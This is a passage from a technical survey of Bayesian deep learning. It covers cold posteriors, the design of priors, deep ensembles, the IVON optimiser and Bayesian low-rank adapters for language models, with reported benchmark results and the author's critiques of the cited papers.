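If those four average 2 and the prior precision is 1, the standard posterior has a mean of 1.60 and a variance of 0.20. With the correct noise variance, the mean is 1.33 and the variance is 0.33. Tempering the likelihood at $T = 2$ gives exactly this second mean and variance.

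The temperature corrects only the slope. If the modeller keeps the noise variance at 1 for prediction, the model still overestimates the noise at $x = 0$ and underestimates it at $x = 1$. Giving the two groups separate noise variances corrects both the slope and the predictions without tempering.

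## Changing the prior instead of the temperature

Instead of cooling the posterior, researchers can correct the likelihood or the prior. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues blamed the prior, although changing the width of their Gaussian prior did not remove the cold posterior effect. Later researchers changed the prior's shape, rewarded confident predictions, or placed the prior on functions instead of weights.

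### Whether a vague prior can generalise

Gelada and Buckman argued in a 2020 blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, that Bayesian networks are only as good as their priors. Large networks can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. Suppose function A labels every photograph correctly, while function B matches A on the training photographs and is wrong on the test photographs. Both have a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' rule gives

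$$\frac{p(A \mid D)}{p(B \mid D)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

If the prior gives A and B the same probability, so does the posterior. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic". With this kind of prior, no amount of training data can reduce uncertainty about new inputs.

For example, a model might have to label 100 photographs, ranked from darkest to brightest, as "dim" or "bright". If every possible set of labels has the same prior probability, then knowing 99 labels doesn't help predict the last one. If the model can instead only choose a threshold in the ranking, with every threshold equally likely, then learning that the 40th photograph is dim and the 60th is bright determines 81 of the labels.

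Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already made a similar point in response to the debate Gelada started on Twitter. Wilson agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, but argues that a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network gives an informative prior over functions, because the architecture already links the predictions for similar images.

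Gelada and Buckman doubt that this is enough. Training usually moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong, and a Gaussian prior gives nearby weights similar densities. They therefore expect good and bad networks to have similar prior probabilities, though they call this part of the argument "pure speculation". But they compare densities at single points, and the posterior average also depends on volume. Networks that generalise can therefore dominate the average if they fill much more of the weight space.

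They also suggest that Bayesian networks may work only because the approximations miss the true posterior. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results from 2021 are strong evidence against this. With a Gaussian prior and no data augmentation, a nearly exact posterior beat ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images. It could not have done so if the prior did not favour functions that generalise. The same posterior did badly on corrupted images, where the prior alone determined some of the relevant weights. The critique is therefore much stronger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

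Wilson adds that "Bayesian methods are not about regularization". A flat prior adds no penalty to the MAP estimate but can still greatly change the average over weights. On this view, the prior doesn't have to regularise, but excess spread is still a problem, and a vaguer prior makes it worse.

### Priors shaped like trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining networks trained without weight decay, so no existing prior would influence the weights. In a fully connected network for MNIST digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning more of them were very large. A Laplace distribution fit these tails reasonably well. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the early layers had somewhat heavy tails and the later ones were nearly Gaussian. Neighbouring weights within a convolutional filter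 also tended to be similar.

A heavy-tailed prior penalizes large weights less than a Gaussian prior does. A weight ten standard deviations from zero adds 50 nats to the penalty under a Gaussian prior, but only 14 under a Laplace prior with the same variance. The Student-t distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, is equivalent to a Gaussian whose width varies randomly from weight to weight. Such priors can shrink most weights strongly and leave a few large, which a Gaussian with one shared width does poorly. They don't help with weights that the data leave unconstrained.

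Fortuin and colleagues tested these priors with a small-batch sampler similar to the one Wenzel and colleagues used. For each setting, they ran five chains of 2,700 passes through the data. For convolutional networks, they also tried a correlated Gaussian prior, in which weights in the same filter are more similar the closer together they are.

| Network | Data | Prior with the best predictions | Effect of cooling with that prior |
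|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | No benefit, sometimes harm |
| Small convolutional | MNIST, FashionMNIST | Correlated Gaussian | Helped |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, augmented | Correlated Gaussian | Helped more than with the ordinary Gaussian |

In the fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors improved the error rate and the NLL at $T = 1$. The improvement held for other activation functions, for two to four layers, and for prior variances four times larger or smaller. These results are good evidence that the wrong prior shape can cause a cold posterior effect. The uncertainty estimates did not improve consistently, though. Calibration got worse on MNIST. On FashionMNIST, calibration got better but detection of unfamiliar images got worse.

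A prior that removes the cold posterior effect isn't necessarily a good one, as the results for small convolutional networks show. At $T = 1$, all the priors performed about equally well. Cooling improved predictions under the Gaussian priors and worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones. The heavy-tailed priors therefore had no cold posterior effect, but the best predictions came from Gaussian priors with cooling.

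In the ResNets, by contrast, the correlated prior improved predictions most at low temperatures, which made the cold posterior effect larger. Turning off data augmentation almost eliminated the effect, as in the other ResNet-20 experiments. The ResNet chains were less consistent with one another than those of the smaller networks, so these results are less certain.

On nine regression datasets, $T = 1$ was always best and the choice of prior made little difference. This is weak evidence, because separate chains gave very different results. Fortuin and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiment with mean-field inference, and all the priors performed similarly.

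### Agents that need uncertainty to explore

Heavy-tailed priors also helped agents that learn by trial and error. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan studied Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Their agent draws one network from the posterior, acts on its estimates for several steps, and then draws another. Uncertainty in the posterior makes the agent try different actions, so one might expect cooling to harm the agent.

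Yet colder agents did better on the small video games mentioned earlier, even on Breakout, for which the team had tuned the agent at $T = 1$. Cooling all the way to $T = 0$ also helped on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. At $T = 0$, the agent consists of ten MAP networks trained in parallel. These networks can still disagree, which probably kept the agent exploring enough.

The team then examined the weights of agents trained on 18 other tasks and found that a Laplace distribution fit them much better than a Gaussian. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same variance improved the agent at $T = 1$ without retuning. A prior fitted to trained weights, with a separate shape for each layer, improved it further. On three games, this learned prior almost closed the gap between $T = 1$ and $T = 0$, even though none of the test games had been used to fit it.

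The new priors made little difference at $T = 0$, where the prior acts only as a regulariser. This suggests that the Gaussian prior regularised the networks adequately but gave the posterior the wrong spread, which the new priors improved.

Changing the likelihood worked less well. The usual Gaussian likelihood described the errors in the reward estimates poorly, so for each game the team fitted a new one to the errors of a fully trained agent. The agent learned nothing on Asterix. On the other games, $T = 1$ now beat $T = 0$, but both did much worse than agents with only the learned prior. The team suspects that the sharply peaked likelihood made training difficult.

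### Priors that favour confident predictions

Marek and colleagues wanted a prior that would directly improve the fit to CIFAR-10. They first showed why widening a Gaussian prior doesn't do this. Networks sampled from a wide prior make very confident predictions, but at $T = 1$ the posterior's predictions on the training images had low confidence regardless of the prior's width. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks sampled from the prior gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%.

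They therefore returned to the Dirichlet factor that Kapoor and colleagues had tried, which is larger for weights that give some classes probabilities near zero. A more basic problem than its numerical instability is that it isn't a valid prior over weights on its own, because its integral over all possible biases in the output layer is infinite. Raising one of these biases pushes the probabilities of the other classes towards zero, and the factor keeps growing as the bias grows.

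Marek and colleagues solve this by limiting the reward. Their DirClip prior multiplies the usual Gaussian prior by a factor for each training image, whose logarithm is

$$\sum_{c}(\alpha - 1)\max\left(\log p(c \mid x, \theta),\ v\right)$$

where $v$ is a floor such as −10 or −50. Lowering $\alpha$ below 1 strengthens the reward for small probabilities, but pushing a probability below the floor earns nothing more. The factor is therefore bounded, and multiplying it by a Gaussian prior always gives a valid prior.

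For a ResNet-20 trained with data augmentation at $T = 1$, lowering $\alpha$ raised the training accuracy of individual posterior samples from 88% to 99%. The test accuracy of the averaged predictions rose from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior. This shows that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require cooling, even with augmentation and the standard likelihood.

Sampling this posterior is difficult, however. From random starting weights, the sampler worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8. Below that, accuracy collapsed to 10%, the same as guessing. The prior doesn't know the correct label, so it pushes each prediction towards whichever class is already closest. If a network is almost certain of a wrong label, the paper's gradient formula implies that a small step changes the log-probability of the correct label in proportion to

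$$2 - K(1 - \alpha)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this is positive only for $\alpha$ above 0.8, which matches the experiment. With 100 classes, the threshold would be 0.98.

Marek and colleagues worked around this by starting the sampler from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The distribution of its predicted probabilities then moved towards the one they had found from random starts, which suggests the sampler had converged. But the method needs ordinary training to find the right region first, and lower values of $\alpha$ needed smaller learning rates.

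DirClip's test likelihood was also poor, and it got worse as $\alpha$ fell, even though accuracy rose. Cooling improved both. Individual DirClip samples gave the correct label a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, while cold posterior samples never gave it one that low. If all eight networks in an average give the correct label a log-probability of −50, the loss on that image is 50, but it drops to 2.2 if just one of them gives the label a probability of 0.9. A larger average is more likely to include such a network, so DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach a likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

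Part of the trouble is that the prior assigns high density to predictions with very small class probabilities, even when those predictions aren't confident. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a prediction split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing on a third, has higher density than one that gives a single class 99% and the other two 0.5% each.

A second prior rewards confidence directly, by multiplying the density by the network's highest class probability raised to the power $1/T - 1$. If the most likely class is the correct one, this factor times the ordinary likelihood equals the cold likelihood exactly. If it is the wrong one, they differ. For one image with two classes at $T = 0.1$:

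| Probability of the correct label | Cold likelihood | Confidence prior times ordinary likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.039 |

The cold likelihood always pushes the network towards the correct answer. The confidence prior creates a second peak at 0.1. A network at that peak has to pass through a region about 40 times less probable to reach the right side. Lower temperatures raise this barrier, and a dataset with thousands of images has thousands of them. Marek and colleagues conclude that samplers of this kind cannot explore the posterior.

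The two distributions become the same as $T$ approaches zero, which gives cold posteriors a partial Bayesian justification. But this prior, like Zhang's, favors confident predictions on each training image, whether or not they are correct. Marek and colleagues still recommend cooling because the cold posterior is much easier to sample.

### Priors on functions

Both of Marek and colleagues' priors depend on a network's predictions but are still distributions over weights. Because many weight settings give the same predictions, multiplying by a Dirichlet factor doesn't make the network's prior predictions follow a Dirichlet distribution. A more direct approach is to choose a distribution over functions, usually a Gaussian process, and fit the network to it. The modeller can then specify how smooth the function should be and how uncertain its predictions should be far from the data, without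 translating these beliefs into a prior over weights.

In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues (2019) replaced the KL term in the ELBO, which compares distributions over weights, with one that compares distributions over functions. They defined it by taking the KL divergence between the distributions of function values at a finite set of inputs, then choosing the largest divergence over all such sets. They noted that the result can be infinite.

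For example, suppose the fitted model can represent only straight lines through the origin, $f(x) = \theta x$, while the prior is a Gaussian process that also allows curves. At the single input $x = 1$, the KL divergence is finite. At inputs 1 and 2 together, every line satisfies $f(2) = 2f(1)$. The Gaussian process gives this relation a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. The ELBO is then minus infinity for every fitted distribution and cannot be used to rank them. The same can happen with a network once the comparison uses more inputs than the network has weights.

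*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt et al., 2020) shows that if the prior and the fitted distribution use the same architecture, the KL divergence between functions is never larger than the one between weights. An ELBO that uses the divergence between functions is then at least as close to $\log p(D)$ as the usual one, because differences between weights that leave the function unchanged no longer count. If the architectures differ, the divergence between functions can be infinite. Burt and colleagues conclude that this divergence is generally not a useful objective between a Gaussian process and a network with finitely many weights.

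Later methods avoid the problem in different ways:

- *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses one architecture for both distributions, which keeps the divergence finite but limits the prior to functions that the network can produce.
- *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) keeps the Gaussian process prior and changes the divergence.
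- *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts both the weight prior and the activation functions until random networks behave like a chosen Gaussian process. The result is still a prior on weights, so the usual KL term applies.

The software library *laplax* includes FSP-Laplace, a 2024 method that combines a Gaussian process prior with the linearised Laplace approximation. Its developers recommend it for scientific problems, where researchers may already know, for example, that a function is periodic. A prior on functions helps less with photographs, because it is much harder to say what a reasonable function looks like for them.

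### Prior family or inference method

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked how much the prior matters with computationally practical inference methods. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without augmentation. They combined four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, which has extremely heavy tails) with seven inference methods. They left out some priors for the Laplace approximation because the software did not support them. For each combination, they cooled the whole posterior from $T = 1$ to $T = 10^{-7}$ and ran three random seeds.

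Two of the methods, Bayes by Backprop (a standard method from 2015) and the newer IVON, were mean-field. A third was the linearised Laplace approximation with independent weights. The other four were particle methods, which train a group of networks together. One force moves each network towards high posterior density, and another pushes the networks apart so that they don't all converge to the same solution.

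The particle methods were Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), in which each network follows an average of the whole group's gradients, and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD), in which each follows its own. Both had a version that pushes the networks' weights apart and another that pushes their predictions apart, since networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. Cooling strengthens the pull towards high density relative to this repulsion, so at very low temperatures WGD is close to training the networks separately.

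The prior family made almost no difference to accuracy. The accuracy curves for the different priors overlapped at nearly every temperature, and no prior was consistently better. The other measures sometimes showed small gaps between priors, for example with WGD on FashionMNIST, but the gaps between inference methods were much larger.

| Method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Large benefit | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
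| Linearised Laplace | Varied | Depended on the measure |
| Particles, weights pushed apart | Little change | Strong, often equal to or better than ordinary training |
| Particles, predictions pushed apart | Slight benefit | Strong, often equal to or better than ordinary training |

Cheng and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation inconsistently. In their results they group it with the mean-field methods as having a "pronounced" cold posterior effect, but in their discussion they call its behaviour "mixed". The separate measures are more informative:

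- **Accuracy:** only slightly better than the mean-field methods.
- **Root Brier score**, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label: also only slightly better than mean-field.
- **NLL:** strong.
- **Calibration error:** considerably worse than the other methods'.

The Laplace curves for NLL, calibration error and Brier score also have sudden spikes at some temperatures. Cheng and colleagues attribute these to tuning for accuracy separately at each temperature, which can select settings that produce poor probabilities. Some of the apparent effect of temperature on this method may therefore come from the tuning.

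They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, and only then trying different simple priors. Their first choice is WGD, or its variant that pushes predictions apart, at a low temperature. This advice is sensible, but the experiment tests priors more narrowly than it may seem.

All four priors assume independent weights centred on zero, and Cheng and colleagues did not vary the priors' widths. They also did not test correlated priors, priors on functions, or priors learned from other tasks, and they warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. They tried only 8 to 18 combinations of learning rate, schedule and batch size per method, so better tuning could change the ranking.

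The choice of networks also matters. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors helped in fully connected networks but not in convolutional ones, and the 2026 study used only convolutional networks. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their mean-field results agree, since Fortuin and colleagues also found that the prior family hardly mattered under mean-field inference. They suspected that the mean-field approximation was too crude to reveal the benefit of a better prior.

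## Ensembles and variational training of large networks

Cheng and colleagues recommend particle methods, which use a force to push several networks apart. A deep ensemble is the same idea without this force. It trains several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. Each network fits the training data as well as an ordinary network because its weights have no added noise. Other methods put a distribution over the weights of a large network and still fit well, but they usually keep that distribution much narrower than the standard posterior.

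### Uncertainty from disagreement

An ensemble's training loss $G$ is the average loss of its members, so averaging doesn't increase it. Its test loss $B$ can't exceed the members' average test loss either. If two members assign the correct label probabilities of 90% and 50%, their NLLs average 0.40, while the averaged prediction of 70% has an NLL of 0.36.

The width of the prior affects an ensemble only through weight decay. In the linear regression example, weight decay gives the loss a single minimum, so every member ends with 1.60 for the first weight and zero for the second, and the ensemble has no uncertainty. Without weight decay, every member ends with 2.00 for the first weight, while the second stays at its random starting value, so its spread across members depends on the initialisation. Members of a neural network ensemble disagree because the loss has many minima and different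 starts lead to different ones. This disagreement is often useful, but nothing guarantees that it has the right size.

A small change makes the ensemble exactly Bayesian in linear regression. Each member gets its own random noise on the labels, and its weight decay pulls towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. With a prior precision and noise variance of 1, a member's first weight is then

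$$\theta = \frac{8 + \varepsilon + \theta_0}{5}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sum of four noise draws and $\theta_0$ is the draw from the prior. This has a mean of 1.60 and a variance of $(4+1)/25 = 0.20$, the same as the exact posterior. The second weight equals its prior draw and keeps a variance of 1. Osband and colleagues, who criticised dropout in 2018, proposed a version of this for neural networks. It makes the spread meaningful, but it also ties the spread to the prior's width again.

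The members of a deep ensemble sit at peaks of the posterior, and in high dimensions almost none of the posterior's samples lie near a peak. The claim in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) that deep ensembles in principle sample from the true posterior is therefore too strong. An ensemble is closer to Wasserstein gradient descent at a very low temperature, where the force that keeps the networks apart has little effect.

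An ensemble can still approximate the posterior's predictions. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments, the ensemble's predicted labels matched the sampler's more often than those from mean-field inference did.

### Ensembles against dropout and mean-field methods

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20 and five runs per method. The ensemble had five members, and the dropout rate was 0.05.

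| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON (mean-field) | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

The ensemble beat every single-run method on accuracy and NLL, and it took five times as much compute to train. Combining five IVON runs did better still, but the calibration error was more than three times that of one run. This happens because the average of networks that are already well calibrated is less confident than the individual networks, even though it is right more often.

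### The IVON update

IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, learns a Gaussian with its own mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[\bar\ell(\theta)] + \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average training loss and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of training examples, $N$, gives the standard ELBO with its sign reversed. In general, the temperature on the KL term is $T = N/\lambda$.

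Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss at $\theta$, using a small batch of examples.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Add $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ to running averages $g$ and $h$, with a small correction that keeps the variance positive.
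5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight decay.
6. Set the variance to $\sigma^2 = 1/(\lambda(h+\delta))$.

The third step works because displacing a weight changes the gradient more where the loss curves more sharply. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $k$, the gradient at $\theta$ contains the term $k(\theta - m)$. Multiplying the gradient by $(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ gives $k$ on average. The estimate reuses a gradient that training needs anyway, so it adds little computation.

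IVON is similar in structure to Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, while IVON divides by the curvature. Training on CIFAR-10 took the same time with IVON as with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Training GPT-2 language models took about 20% longer with IVON.

### Results on ImageNet and GPT-2

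Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 passes through the data. They tested IVON both with the mean weights alone and with predictions averaged over 64 samples.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

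SGD is the fairer baseline, since AdamW often does poorly on image networks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that another AdamW setting might narrow its gap. Most of the accuracy gain over SGD is already present with the mean weights, so it comes from training with noise rather than from averaging predictions, which mainly improves calibration. Shen and colleagues suggest that the noise steers training towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

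They also trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on 49 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, was lower with IVON than with AdamW at every size: 17.9 versus 18.1 at 125 million weights, 14.1 versus 14.5 at 355 million, and 12.6 versus 13.0 at 773 million. IVON's training loss was no higher than AdamW's, so there was no sign of underfitting. Averaging over samples lowered perplexity further only when more than eight were used.

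The averaging doesn't always help. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-20 had a calibration error of 0.020 with the mean weights and 0.060 with samples, and its NLL was slightly worse than SGD's. On the IMDB reviews, a small recurrent network was 89.6% accurate with the mean weights and 87.7% accurate with samples. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, so the ImageNet network used filter response normalisation.

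### Whether IVON ran at the standard temperature

Shen and colleagues nominally used a temperature of $T = 1$ for ImageNet, CIFAR and TinyImageNet, where they set $\lambda = N$. They don't list $\lambda$ for GPT-2, though their general guide recommends starting from $N$. For fine-tuning on very small datasets, they found that a larger $\lambda$, and therefore a temperature below 1, could improve results.

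This makes the 92.7% on CIFAR-10 puzzling, because careful sampling from the standard posterior reached only about 87% to 90% with similar networks. The likely explanation is a third setting, the initial curvature $h_0$, which sets the width of the Gaussians at the start of training. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. The starting standard deviations are calculated from the published settings, which give the prior a standard deviation of 0.316.

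| Initial curvature | Starting standard deviation | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 |

Guessing gives an NLL of 2.303. All five rows have the same prior, likelihood and temperature, so they share the same objective. If training reached the optimum of that objective, the starting width shouldn't matter.

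This happens because the running average of the curvature changes slowly. Each step replaces only 0.001% of the old value, so about 13.5% of the initial curvature remains after the 200,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 runs. If the data don't constrain a weight, its curvature should fall to zero and its variance should return to the prior's. Instead, the curvature falls from 0.5 to about 0.068, which gives a standard deviation of 0.017, 18 times smaller than the prior's. With the GPT-2 settings, the final standard deviation is 19 times smaller than the prior's, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

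For these unconstrained weights, the effect is the same as cooling the whole posterior to about $T = 0.003$. Weights with high curvature are much less affected. The initial curvature therefore acts as a hidden temperature, so IVON's good results are little evidence of how the optimum of the standard ELBO would predict. Ryum and Kang's wide mean-field networks are another example, since they also stopped long before their posterior widths reached the prior's.

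The worst rows may have a different cause. Shen and colleagues warn that a small initial curvature can destabilise training, and starting with a wide distribution over the weights may make the gradients too noisy to train the means at all. Tuning may also explain part of the difference between their results and those of Cheng and colleagues, who found in November 2026 that IVON was among the weakest methods even after cooling.

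There is some direct evidence that IVON approximates the posterior well. An earlier version won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a near-exact posterior. The winning entry combined five IVON runs, though, so ensembling accounts for part of the result.

### Weighting the likelihood by parameters per example

Harvey and colleagues explicitly temper the posterior by multiplying the log-likelihood by $D/N$, where $D$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of examples. This is equivalent to using a temperature of $T = N/D$. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the temperature is about 0.00004 with 1,000 images and 0.002 with 50,000.

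Their goal is to learn the prior's width during training, without a validation set. For a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian $q$ with one shared variance $\sigma_q^2$, the best prior variance is $\sigma_q^2 + d^2$, where $d^2$ is the mean squared distance of the weights from the prior's centre. Substituting this into the KL term gives

$$\text{KL} = \frac{D}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{\sigma_q^2}\right)$$

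This formula shows why the standard ELBO fails here. As in wide networks, the KL term can't exceed the gain in log-likelihood over guessing, which is at most $N \ln C$ for $C$ classes. With 1,000 images in ten classes, the limit is 2,303 nats. Spread over 25 million weights, this allows an average movement of only 1.4% of $\sigma_q$, so the noise in the weights is much larger than what they have learned. The multiplier raises the limit to $D\ln C$, which allows movements of up to ten times the noise.

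Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained image networks on photographs of objects, flowers and pets, and the language model BERT on news articles. They centred the prior on the pretrained weights and compared their method with ordinary training that used a grid search to choose the weight decay.

| Task | Grid search: accuracy, NLL | Weighted ELBO: accuracy, NLL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 88.7%, 0.40 | 88.5%, 0.44 |
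| ResNet-50, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 97.3%, 0.09 | 96.8%, 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, 510 flower images | 86.1%, 0.65 | 84.5%, 0.71 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 370 pet images | 89.1%, 0.38 | 90.7%, 0.32 |

The fit is close to that of ordinary training, and the method saves a lot of time. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the grid search took 88.5 hours and the weighted ELBO took 2.2. Compared with the standard ELBO, the weighting also cut calibration error from 43.9% to 3.5% for a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With BERT, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.8% on 400 articles and from 93.4% to 94.4% on 120,000. (The published NLLs for BERT can't be right as averages per article. With 7.6% of labels wrong, the NLL must be at least 0.05, but the paper gives 0.02.)

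These results support using the weighting to choose the prior's width. They are weaker evidence about uncertainty because Harvey and colleagues compute accuracy from the mean weights alone. As described earlier, the variance is also too small far from the data, and in the wide linear networks of Zhang and Randrianarisoa, temperatures that fall this fast do not recover the exact mean.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

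A language model with billions of weights leaves little room for a distribution over all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the problem by keeping the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adding a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A rank-8 adapter adds 65,536 new weights to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, whose 16.8 million original weights stay fixed. Bayesian versions put a distribution over some or all of the new weights, so the KL term sums over far fewer weights. Since $B$ starts at zero, an adapter that learns nothing leaves the pretrained model intact, whereas a whole network that returns to its prior makes random predictions.

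Here too, the usual problem is overfitting. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of two-choice questions called WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 76.0%, but NLL worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. Giving each answer a probability of 50% yields an NLL of 0.69. The fine-tuned model was so confident in its wrong answers that spreading probability more evenly between the two choices was bound to help.

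Cong and colleagues compared several methods on a Llama model with three billion weights. The table gives averages over six sets of reasoning questions. BLoB is a mean-field method that treats only $A$ as uncertain.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (AdamW) | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Linearised Laplace, correlated weights | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
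| Linearised Laplace, independent weights | 76.4% | 19.9% | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

Sampling lowered BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points but gave it the best calibration and NLL. IVON's accuracy barely fell, and its calibration improved less than BLoB's, as one would expect from a narrower distribution. The widths of IVON's posterior also depend on $\lambda$, which Cong and colleagues say can be set above $N$ to make the posterior colder and training steadier.

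Two other papers from 2026 report similar patterns. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, replace the adapter with one based on Gaussian processes. They report 84% lower calibration error and 76% lower NLL than ordinary LoRA in the best cases. Accuracy is competitive, and training takes about 1.2 times the resources. *BaLoRA* (2026) multiplies each entry of $A$ by noise whose size depends on the input, and its ELBO has a KL weight of 1. Because the noise is multiplicative, an entry at zero has no uncertainty, as with dropout.

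Cong and colleagues' table omits an important baseline, temperature scaling, which leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues compared temperature scaling with eight other approaches, including dropout, ensembles of ten adapters and BLoB, on models with up to 14 billion weights. On a standard set of science questions, it was competitive with BLoB and another recent Bayesian method at every model size. The results of all the methods converged as the WinoGrande training set grew.

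The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when data were scarce and the model had to choose which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten examples of matching a graph to its formula and added ten at a time. Every Bayesian method except Laplace had a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning. ScalaBL did best, and it treats only one number per rank as uncertain, or eight for each adapted matrix. Bayesian predictions in these tests need ten passes through the model, so they are much slower than predictions from a single pass.

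One of the methods, Training-Free Bayesianization, protects the fit by limiting how much noise it adds to a trained adapter. It searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on a set of familiar examples within a chosen tolerance. The tolerance, rather than the prior, therefore determines the uncertainty.

### Low-rank posteriors for whole networks

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write every weight matrix as a low-rank product, $W = AB^\top$, with no fixed $W_0$. They train the network from scratch, learning a mean-field distribution over both factors. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with rank 20 then needs 80,000 means and standard deviations instead of two million.

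The factors are independent, but the weights they produce are not. Two weights in the same row of $W$ share entries of $A$, so they move together. For different columns $j$ and $l$ of row $i$, the covariance is

$$\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\,\mathbb{E}[B_{lk}]\,\text{Var}(A_{ik})$$

This doesn't automatically supply the correlations that mean-field inference lacks. In the earlier example with two weights whose errors cancel, both weights have the same mean and their exact correlation is −0.98. A single factor would give them a positive correlation and increase the excess variance. A second factor with opposite signs in $B$ could make the correlation negative, so the rank affects the uncertainty as well as the fit.

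Toure and Stephens prove that cutting the best full matrix to rank $r$ raises the expected loss by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the matrix's singular values in decreasing order. This increase is small if the singular values fall quickly, as Toure and Stephens find in trained networks. The bound applies to the best matrix of rank $r$, which training may not find. A product of two independent factors also made the slope vanish in wide linear networks, so a strong KL term could switch factors off here too. The paper's training objective includes an adjustable weight on the KL term.

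On tabular, text, time-series and image data, the method was competitive with an ensemble of five networks, with up to 33 times fewer parameters. It detected unfamiliar inputs much better than ordinary mean-field inference and was often better calibrated. Ensembles sometimes still had a better likelihood on familiar data.

### Where each method gets its uncertainty

| Method | Source of uncertainty | Cost to the fit | Hidden tempering |
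|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between separate networks | None, but several times the training compute | Each member is a zero-temperature solution |
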